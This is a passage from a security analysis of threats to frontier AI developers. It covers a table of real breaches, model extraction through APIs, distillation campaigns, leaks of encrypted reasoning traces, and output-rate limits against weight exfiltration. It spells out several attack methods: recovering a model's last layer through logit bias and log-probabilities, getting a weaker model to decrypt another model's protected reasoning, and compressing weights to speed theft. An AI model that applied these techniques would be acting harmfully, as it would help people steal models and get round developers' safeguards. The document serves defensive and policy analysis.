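In July 2024 KnowBe4, which is not a frontier AI company but trains other companies' staff to resist phishing, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The operative used a stolen American identity and a doctored photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4's security team noticed when the new employee's laptop started loading malware. An ML expert on the interview panel might have exposed an unskilled applicant, but would not have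 helped against a competent engineer using a false name.

### Break-ins and open doors

In early 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. The intruder reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It is not publicly known how the intruder got in.

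In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ took source code, information about graphics cards and the logins of 71,000 employees from Nvidia. Jeffrey, who heads the non-profit Palisade Research and used to be on Anthropic's security team, describes the attack in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. According to the talk, the group, which Jeffrey only half-jokingly calls teenagers, got its first access entirely by deceiving people and then moved from system to system. It used no zero-days. Hugging Face disclosed another intrusion in May 2024. It suspected that someone had accessed some of the keys and passwords its customers stored there, but did not disclose how they got in.

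Three developers simply left something open:

- In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.
- An xAI employee published a working key on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, it opened dozens of private models, some of them unreleased. A security company warned the employee in early March 2025, but the key still worked at the end of April.
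- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally shipped a debugging file with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anyone who downloaded it could reconstruct about half a million lines of the program's source code. Anthropic attributed the release to human error.

There is no public evidence that a thief found the DeepSeek database before Wiz did, or that anyone misused the xAI key, so both count as near misses. An attacker who found either would have needed only a web browser or a few lines of code to exploit it. The xAI key gave access to models but not to their weights, so a thief could have used the models only until xAI cancelled the key.

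### Coming in through a supplier

The malicious PyTorch component of December 2022 was an early supply-chain attack on AI developers, and two attacks in March 2026 reached much further. The first affected LiteLLM, a free library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. The attackers had already compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. This let them publish two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from every machine that installed them.

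One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for leading AI developers. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor while it investigated. Although this attack targeted an AI library and hit an AI supplier, the malicious code searched for the same cloud keys it would have sought at a bank.

A week later, attackers took over the account of a developer who maintains Axios, a component that web programs use to send requests, and published malicious versions of it. Google's threat analysts attributed the attack to a North Korean group that mainly seeks money. OpenAI then found that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded and run one of those versions. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The company found no evidence that the attackers had taken the certificate or any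 user data, but it replaced the certificate. It traced the problem to a configuration error that made the process fetch the newest version instead of one that somebody had checked.

Suppliers can also lose data that a developer has given them. In November 2025 an attacker sent deceptive text messages to staff at Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker stole the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's API customers, but no chats, passwords or API keys. The stolen details could help someone phish those customers, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

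The most striking case of access through a supplier involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

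The guess required familiarity with Anthropic's habits, not an understanding of neural networks. Security engineers call this weakness broken access control, and the remedy is to check each user's permission for each model instead of relying on a secret address. The group could send requests to Mythos Preview but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out. However, if a model is restricted because of what it can do, even temporary use by the wrong people defeats the purpose.

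### The tally

In the table's last column, "useful" means that knowledge of machine learning or AI hardware would have helped but was not necessary.

| Date | Target | Asset | Route | ML knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | Nvidia | Source code, chip information, staff logins | Social engineering | Not needed |
| May 2022 to Apr 2023 | Google | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and related systems | Employee's uploads to a personal account | Useful to both sides |
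| Dec 2022 | Users of PyTorch's test version | Login keys and small files | Malicious package with a duplicate name | Not needed |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of its technology | Intrusion into internal messaging, entry point not public | Unknown |
| Mar 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Leak after release to approved researchers | Not needed |
| Jan 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | Customer's employee | Useful to the defender |
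| May 2024 | Hugging Face | Customers' keys and passwords (suspected) | Not public | Unknown |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | Chats and secret keys (exposed) | Database without a password | Not needed |
| Mar to Apr 2025 | xAI | Use of private and unreleased models (exposed) | Key published by an employee | Not needed |
| Jul 2025 | xAI | Confidential files on Grok (alleged) | Employee's copying to a personal system | Useful to both sides |
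| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, through Mixpanel | Names and email addresses of API customers | Phishing by text message | Not needed |
| Mar 2026 | Mercor, through LiteLLM | Company data | Malicious update | Not needed |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI, through Axios | Certificate for signing applications (exposed) | Malicious update | Not needed |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code | Packaging mistake | Not needed |
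| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Contractor's access and a guessed address | Not needed |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Conversations (alleged attempt) | Hidden recorder | Not needed |
| Reported Oct 2026 | Nvidia | None known | Alleged intimate relationship with a spy | Not needed |
| Reported Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Jobs with inside access | False identities | Useful to both sides in technical interviews |

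Sixteen cases have public accounts detailed enough to judge whether attackers or defenders needed knowledge of machine learning. Neither needed it in any of these cases, though it would have been useful in four. How the attackers got into OpenAI's messaging system and Hugging Face remains unknown.

Eight of the 18 cases depended on a trusted person or someone trying to become one, if the disputed Nvidia affair counts. Four came through a supplier's software or systems, three resulted from the developer's own mistakes and one from social engineering by an outsider. The high share of insiders fits the views of the experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, who ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern.

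Only two of the 18 cases involved weights, and neither set came from a developer's own servers. No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. Three cases have only a weak connection to a state. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage, China denies the allegation about Huang, and OpenAI seems to have been one of many organisations that happened to download the malicious version of Axios.

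### How far the record can be trusted

None of the 16 clear cases needed ML knowledge. If they were a random sample of all attacks, the true share of attacks that need it would probably be under about 17 percent. With a true share of *p*, the chance of seeing no such attack in 16 would be (1 − *p*)^16, which falls below 5 percent once *p* is above about 17 percent.

The 16 cases are not a random sample, and this could change the conclusion. If attacks requiring ML knowledge were only a fifth as likely to become public as other attacks, the same cases would be compatible with about half of all attacks requiring it. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the direction of each bias is what matters.

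State operations are the largest gap in the public record. Jeffrey argues that most are never detected, because most of the targets named in leaked US National Security Agency records never appear in public breach reports. In early 2024, Jeffrey expected that states had already stolen weights and other crucial secrets from AI companies. This was an informed guess by someone who had left Anthropic two years earlier. The comparison with the leaked records shows only that such a theft could have stayed hidden. The absence of a confirmed case is equally weak evidence that no theft has happened.

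Few state operations appear in the public record, so it makes attackers look less skilled and less well funded than they are. The known cases involve teenagers, careless employees and a $14 recorder. It is less clear whether the record also makes attacks look more conventional than they are. Jeffrey's examples of state theft from other industries include the designs of the F-35 fighter, which Chinese hackers reached through less secure contractors, and 22 million records from US security clearances. Another example, spyware that took over an iPhone through a message its owner never had to open, required extraordinary skill but no machine learning. If states steal from AI developers in the same ways, the hidden cases would support the premise that most of the risk comes from familiar attacks, but cast doubt on the next premise, that familiar defences stop them.

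Most of the cases also involve assets that are easier to steal than weights, such as a conversation, a key or a PDF file. They therefore probably make eavesdropping and casual copying look more important to weight theft than they are. No public case from a closed developer shows the last step, when thieves try to move the weights file. Understanding how a developer stores and serves its models is most likely to matter at that step.

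Whether a breach becomes public depends on the law and on the company's interests. Privacy laws often require companies to report the loss of customers' personal data, and listed companies have to warn investors of serious risks, but few comparable rules apply to a stolen training method. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion partly because no customer information was involved, and the public learned of it only because people talked to a reporter. Publicly known breaches are therefore skewed towards cases like Mixpanel, in which both the asset and the attack were ordinary. Prosecutions also inflate the share of insiders, because an engineer in California is easier to arrest than a hacker abroad.

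Companies also word their disclosures carefully, so "no indications" that anyone took weights may mean that investigators examined complete logs and found nothing, or that the logs couldn't have shown a theft. This ambiguity is a particular problem with attacks that leave few traces. A side-channel attack may not touch any files, and model extraction can look like a paying customer's ordinary use. A security team that doesn't know about these methods wouldn't look for them, so if defenders lack ML knowledge, the record would contain no AI-specific attacks even if some had occurred.

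Two biases have the opposite effect. First, ordinary attacks are so common that most never make the news. Every large company has many quickly resolved incidents in which a phishing message captures one employee's password, and the table omits these. Second, novel attacks on AI attract researchers and journalists, who would have been eager to report a real theft of weights by such a method. AI-specific attacks that leave evidence should therefore be over-represented, but none appeared in the count.

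The recorded breaches also reflect weak defences. Thieves had no reason to try anything harder when they could find a key on GitHub or use a laptop to upload confidential documents to a personal account. As developers close those routes, a larger share of the remaining attacks will be difficult, and some may require ML knowledge. For now, a developer that still has such openings gains more from closing them than from preparing for attacks that nobody has yet seen.

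## Copying a model through its public interface

A developer that sells access to a model has to answer requests from strangers, and every answer reveals something about the model. Model extraction and distillation, the two attacks on RAND's list that clearly work only on models, both exploit this without a break-in. Researchers have used extraction to recover a single layer from a few old models, with the owner's permission, while Chinese companies have allegedly used distillation to train rivals to American models, sending them well over 150 million requests.

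### Recovering one layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out some of the weights of OpenAI's commercial models by sending them ordinary requests (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). The team came from Google DeepMind, three universities and OpenAI.

The attack exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. By then the model has reduced the prompt *p* to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, *g*(*p*). The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix **W**. The product, **W***g*(*p*), gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. **W** has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden vector, with far more rows than columns. The largest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 8,192 numbers in its hidden vector.

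To see why this matters, suppose a toy model has four tokens, A to D, and a hidden vector of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The last layer gives A the score *x*, B the score *y*, C the score *x* + *y* and D the score 2*x* − *y*. The attacker sees only the values of the four scores.

| | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
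| Prompt 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row of scores is twice the second minus the first. The scores from any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

Those two rows also contain a transformed version of the last layer. Each column holds a token's pair of scores, which is (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C and (0, 5) for D. The true pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). In both versions, C is A plus B, and D is twice A minus B. The two versions differ only by a 2-by-2 matrix, which the attacker can't determine because a model with the transformed layer and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores. Researchers call this recovering the layer up to a linear transformation.

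Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looked for a sudden drop in those contributions. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of significant directions rose with the number of prompts and leveled off at 2,048, the true size of the hidden vector.

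No commercial API returned a complete list of scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens of their choice through a setting called logit bias. The team raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five, then subtracted the amount it had added. It repeated this to recover the missing scores.

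| OpenAI model | Size of hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. To protect the weights, the team extracted the layer itself only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

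OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing requests that both use logit bias and ask for log-probabilities, a combination that made the attack ten times cheaper. Removing logit bias altogether would be safer, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough, because the team also found a slower method that needs only logit bias.

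Finding this leak required understanding the mathematics of language models. A security engineer reviewing the API would probably have seen two harmless settings. But once the researchers explained the problem, any competent product team could restrict the settings.

### Why one layer is far from the whole model

The last layer of the largest LLaMA holds about 262 million of its 65 billion parameters, or 0.4 percent. An attacker who copies this layer learns the model's width, which gives some indication of its total size. The layer might also help with other attacks, but it can't produce answers without the rest of the model.

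The method stops at the last layer because only that layer is a plain multiplication. The earlier layers include non-linear steps, so their effects can't be reduced to mixtures of a few rows. Researchers had already copied some very small neural networks completely, but those methods depend on changing the input by tiny amounts, which an attacker can't do when the input is made of whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for copying deeper layers.

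Two years later, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) got slightly further. It describes a way to detect a bottleneck one layer down, where the model compresses its information into fewer numbers than the last layer's width suggests. This gives a clue about the deeper layer's shape but does not reveal its weights. The paper calls its contributions modest.

The amount of data doesn't rule out a complete extraction. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token of output can carry at most about 17 bits of information. Conveying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would therefore take at least 750 billion tokens, and that many would cost under $4 million at the price RAND used for inference. Real answers are partly predictable and carry much less information per token, so the true number would be higher. Attackers mainly lack a method, and somebody could find one. RAND's experts may have disagreed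 so widely about extraction because a small part of a model turned out to be very cheap to steal, but nobody knew how to get the rest.

### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation needs no such breakthrough. The distiller sends a large set of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and train the student to get higher grades.

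Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that covertly distil a competitor's models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

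The White House made similar accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed official account is a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

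The agencies added that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

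Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, gives much larger figures than the company's February post.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
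| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. The total also includes exchanges for other purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, though they saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and development.

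All of these figures come from Anthropic, which says it is a victim and has used the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It based its February attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. The general pattern is easier to believe than any single number, because OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation attacks. Google said one attack involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

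It is harder to tell how much copying improved the student models. Kimi K3 comes close to Fable 5 on some tests, but the scores don't show how much of that performance came from Claude and how much from the work of Moonshot's own engineers.

### The hidden reasoning

Answers are most valuable to a distiller when they include the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers, because the student model can then imitate the method as well as the result. Developers therefore show customers only a summary of the trace, or none of it.

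The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so many developers send the encrypted trace to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reported in August that this arrangement had a serious weakness at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An attacker could give a strong model's encrypted trace to a weaker, less protected model from the same company and get it to repeat the contents in plain text. The attacker did not have to break the encryption or get past the strong model's safeguards.

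Distillers had similar ideas. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references that Claude returned in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn them back into full traces in new sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July against the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database.

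In October, the security company Xint disclosed another flaw in OpenAI's API, this one in compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that the flaw let researchers extract raw reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds from API users. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this worked because reasoning traces could be moved from one model to another. Becker (2026) said in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that the flaw had made large-scale distillation of leading models possible.

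Much of this is what a cryptographer would call a replay attack, in which someone reuses a valid encrypted message where it doesn't belong. The usual remedy is to tie the message to its original context, and both companies have since done something like this. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that followed it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering what comes before Claude's reasoning. The unfamiliar part is that a language model could read the encrypted message, and attackers could prompt it to reveal the contents. Finding every prompt that works is a problem for people who study models.

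OpenAI has made its models better at resisting attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. In its internal tests, such attempts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. A low success rate gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic saw one developer send over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then build a larger campaign on the few that worked. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes.

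### Is distillation weight theft?

Distilling a model through its public interface is not literally weight theft. No weights leave the developer's machines, and the student model has different weights and often a different architecture. The distiller still needs chips, engineers and a model to start from, whereas someone who steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run them. The developer also sold or gave away the answers used to train the student. Just Security argues that the wrongdoing lies in the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of defences, since distillation is often legitimate.

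A student model can also learn only from the outputs its teacher produces. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards and switched to models it considered less protected. A thief with Fable's weights could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning. Anthropic also saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

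The opposing answer starts from the purpose of protecting weights, which is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. A good enough student has those abilities without the teacher's safeguards, and training one costs far less than developing a model independently. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects. If the student's owner then publishes its weights, anyone can use them. RAND included distillation in its list for similar reasons, and Lawfare treats distillation and model extraction as the same thing.

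Distillation is better understood as a substitute for weight theft. Even if a developer guarded the weights file perfectly, a competitor could acquire many of the model's abilities through its public interface. A company that can no longer learn much from the interface may also have more reason to steal the file.

The known breaches of AI developers didn't clearly require knowledge of machine learning, but every distillation campaign did, because its purpose was to train a model. If the goal is only to protect the weights, these campaigns don't weaken the premise that most of the risk lies in familiar attacks. But the premise looks much weaker if the goal is to keep a model's abilities from spreading, because the best-documented attacks of 2026 are AI-specific.

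### Which defences need machine-learning researchers

Even so, much of the defence against distillation is fraud and abuse work. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the distillers there used resellers known as "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Many of the methods that banks and online shops have used for years against organised fake accounts also apply here, such as matching payment details, checking identities and spotting accounts that act in unison. The agencies also advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate.

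Simple query limits achieve little against such networks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A programmer running an AI agent can send hundreds of requests in a day, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba would also hurt legitimate customers. A smaller campaign is even easier to hide. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would come to only 30 per account if they were spread across 5,000 accounts.

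Carlini and colleagues identified the same difficulty with using query limits to defend against extraction. A limit per customer fails if the attacker has many accounts, and pooling every customer's queries to look for patterns creates privacy risks. They also warned that attackers can often defeat systems that detect malicious queries.

To detect copying, a developer also has to know which requests to look for. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Such a prompt is suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. A fraud analyst can find the coordination, but judging whether the requests target an ability that would be valuable in training takes someone who knows how developers build training sets. Anthropic has built classifiers for this purpose, including some that detect attempts to draw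 out reasoning.

Altering the answers requires the most knowledge of machine learning. The agencies recommend that developers subtly change their responses to suspected distillers without telling the account holder, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning or taking a different correct route to the answer. To test whether this works, a developer has to train one student model on the normal answers and another on the altered ones, then compare them. OpenAI ran such an experiment on coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei, students trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries.

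That result supports the use of summaries, but shortening a trace isn't enough to protect it. *Compress-Distill* took about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open models and had other models compress them to between 9 and 21 percent of their original length. Students trained on the short versions remained highly accurate. This doesn't show that summaries fail as a defence, because the compression was meant to preserve what a student needs, while a developer's summary is meant to withhold it. To withhold it, the developer has to work out which parts of a trace students learn from, and the answer may change with each new model or training method.

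The agencies say the Chinese companies also use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A change large enough to ruin the training data may therefore be large enough that the distiller notices it and switches to another account.

Altered answers can also harm legitimate customers. SecureWorld notes that a large business or a team running benchmarks can look like a distiller, and now that the practice of altering answers is public, heavy users may wonder whether they are getting worse ones. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a developer first has to recognise which users are researchers or evaluators. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning from anyone who pays for it, because a trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone has to weigh these harms against the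 protection gained, and neither a fraud team nor a research team can measure both alone.

Some companies distill a model without querying it themselves. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought transcripts from vendors who collected them through other applications and routing services. Martindale considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks, because the people who asked the questions may be genuine customers who don't know their conversations are being saved. Contracts with resellers and investigations of the trade in transcripts may help more than changes to the model.

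Distillers can also use an open-weight model as the teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that the best ones are now strong enough for the job and may be easier to distil from, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT. If the agencies are right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a company that distils Kimi K3 gets some of Fable 5's abilities without sending Anthropic any requests.

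## Keeping weights inside systems that must use them

Stealing the weights themselves, rather than training a student model on the model's outputs, means copying files that the developer's own machines read constantly. Security engineers have protected constantly used secrets before. For example, banks keep the keys that approve card payments in sealed devices that use the keys but never reveal them. But a payment key is tiny and does one job, while a frontier model takes up a terabyte or more and researchers keep finding new ways to use it.

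RAND recommends narrow software interfaces from SL3. From SL4, it adds hardware limits on how much data can leave and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing. All three have a familiar aim, so they are a good test of the premise that familiar defences stop familiar attacks.

### Using weights without reading them

RAND would stop everyone, including authorised staff, from reading the weights file directly, so that one phished password would not be enough to copy it. Staff would instead send requests to a program that holds the weights and carries out a short list of operations.

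The list is very short for a public service, which takes in text and returns tokens, perhaps with their scores. Fine-tuning needs more, and RAND proposes two operations for it. The first runs the model forwards. It takes embedding vectors, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its text, and returns the output of the last layer. The second runs backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the network to find out what should change. It takes the error signal at the last layer and returns the signal at the inputs.

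Checking that such a list is safe takes some mathematics as well as software review. If a function returns one weight, chosen by its position, anyone who calls it often enough can copy the whole file. RAND warns that the same is true of a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the result. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and researchers often write new ones. An engineer could write one whose "loss" is the value of a particular weight, and a reviewer who didn't know what loss functions normally contain might approve it.

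RAND's proposal for fine-tuning may have a gap of its own, because it would let researchers send embedding vectors. They could then make tiny changes to the input that API customers can't, and extracting a whole network requires such changes. The risk may be slight, since extraction methods of this kind have worked only on very small networks and RAND would give this interface only to trusted researchers. Still, only someone who follows the research on model extraction is likely to notice the gap.

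The main drawback of confining weights to these systems is that it hinders research. According to RAND, many existing workflows need full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). Researchers would have to do without these tools unless someone rewrote them.

For work that no fixed list of operations can cover, researchers could run any code they liked on a server that accepts unlimited input but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but a thief who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months. The right limit is evidently unsettled, since RAND's other suggestion is to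 cap total output at 1 percent of the weights' size per year, and 50 full allowances would come to 60 times that cap for a one-terabyte model.

The most flexible and most old-fashioned arrangement is a room where engineers work freely with the weights on computers that have no network connection and no working USB ports. Guards make sure that no electronic device enters or leaves. This is expensive and hard to expand, but a security engineer could set it up without knowing anything about AI.

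The same engineer can control who uses each interface. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Choosing which operations to allow takes different knowledge, because someone has to work out which experiments each restriction would rule out.

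RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that let people use the weights without copying them would make the disagreement matter less, because each person with access would be a smaller risk.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

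A thief who gets past the interfaces still has to move the file. Sending a terabyte takes 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 93 days at one megabit per second. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, which makes a file as large as the weights slow to steal. RAND wants developers to enforce the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster, so that even an attacker who controls every program on the server can't exceed it.

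*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of how much slowing a theft helps the developer. If the chance of detection is *p* per day, a theft that takes *T* days stays hidden with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 1 percent per day, a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time, while a 2.2-hour theft almost always succeeds.

The cap can't be lower than the traffic the service needs. Suppose a service emits 10 billion tokens a day. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the answers come to 40 gigabytes a day, or an average of 3.7 megabits per second. A cap of one megabit per second would cut off most customers. A cap high enough for all the answers would also let out a terabyte every 25 days, and no one could tell from the volume alone whether the traffic contained answers or weights.

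RAND's example of a hardware limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, which this service would use up in 30 hours. RAND allows a developer to keep several separate protected copies, so the service could run on about 300 of them, each under its own cap and producing around 400 tokens a second. But a thief who broke into all of them could take a different part of the file from each and have the whole terabyte in the same 25 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

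Compression shortens all these times. Developers have often stored each parameter in 16 bits, but models still work reasonably well with 4, so a thief has to copy only a quarter of the data. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it with further training on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training used. Its accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6 percent.

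| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At the service's 40 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 25 days |
| A quarter (250 gigabytes) | 33 minutes | 23 days | 6 days |
| A sixteenth (62.5 gigabytes) | 8 minutes | 6 days | 38 hours |
| A hundredth (10 gigabytes) | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 6 hours |

If the chance of detection stays at 1 percent per day, compressing the weight file to a sixteenth of its size raises the chance of a successful theft at one megabit per second from 39 to 94 percent.

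The lower rows are much less certain than the one-quarter figure. Brown and colleagues describe their result as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold, and they showed it on a model about two thousand times smaller than Kimi K3. They suggest that larger models could shrink a hundredfold or more, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test what a large model could still do after that much compression.

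The table also assumes that the weights start at 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so a thief would gain almost nothing from the first step. Even at 1.15 bits per parameter, they would fill 400 gigabytes and take 37 days to transfer out at one megabit per second.

RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of their weights is at most a tenth of the file size. This is partly because many models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their sub-networks to process each token, and a thief might get dangerous abilities from a quarter of the weights. A network engineer can enforce any limit on outbound data, but choosing the limit requires estimating how small a useful copy could be. That estimate will change as compression research advances.

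### The dispute over output limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about these caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly restrict legitimate use. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Supporters and sceptics may have had different systems in mind. A research cluster mostly needs to send out charts, measurements and text samples, so it could work under a cap thousands of times lower than a public service needs. The arithmetic favours the supporters' case for research clusters but the sceptics' case for public APIs.

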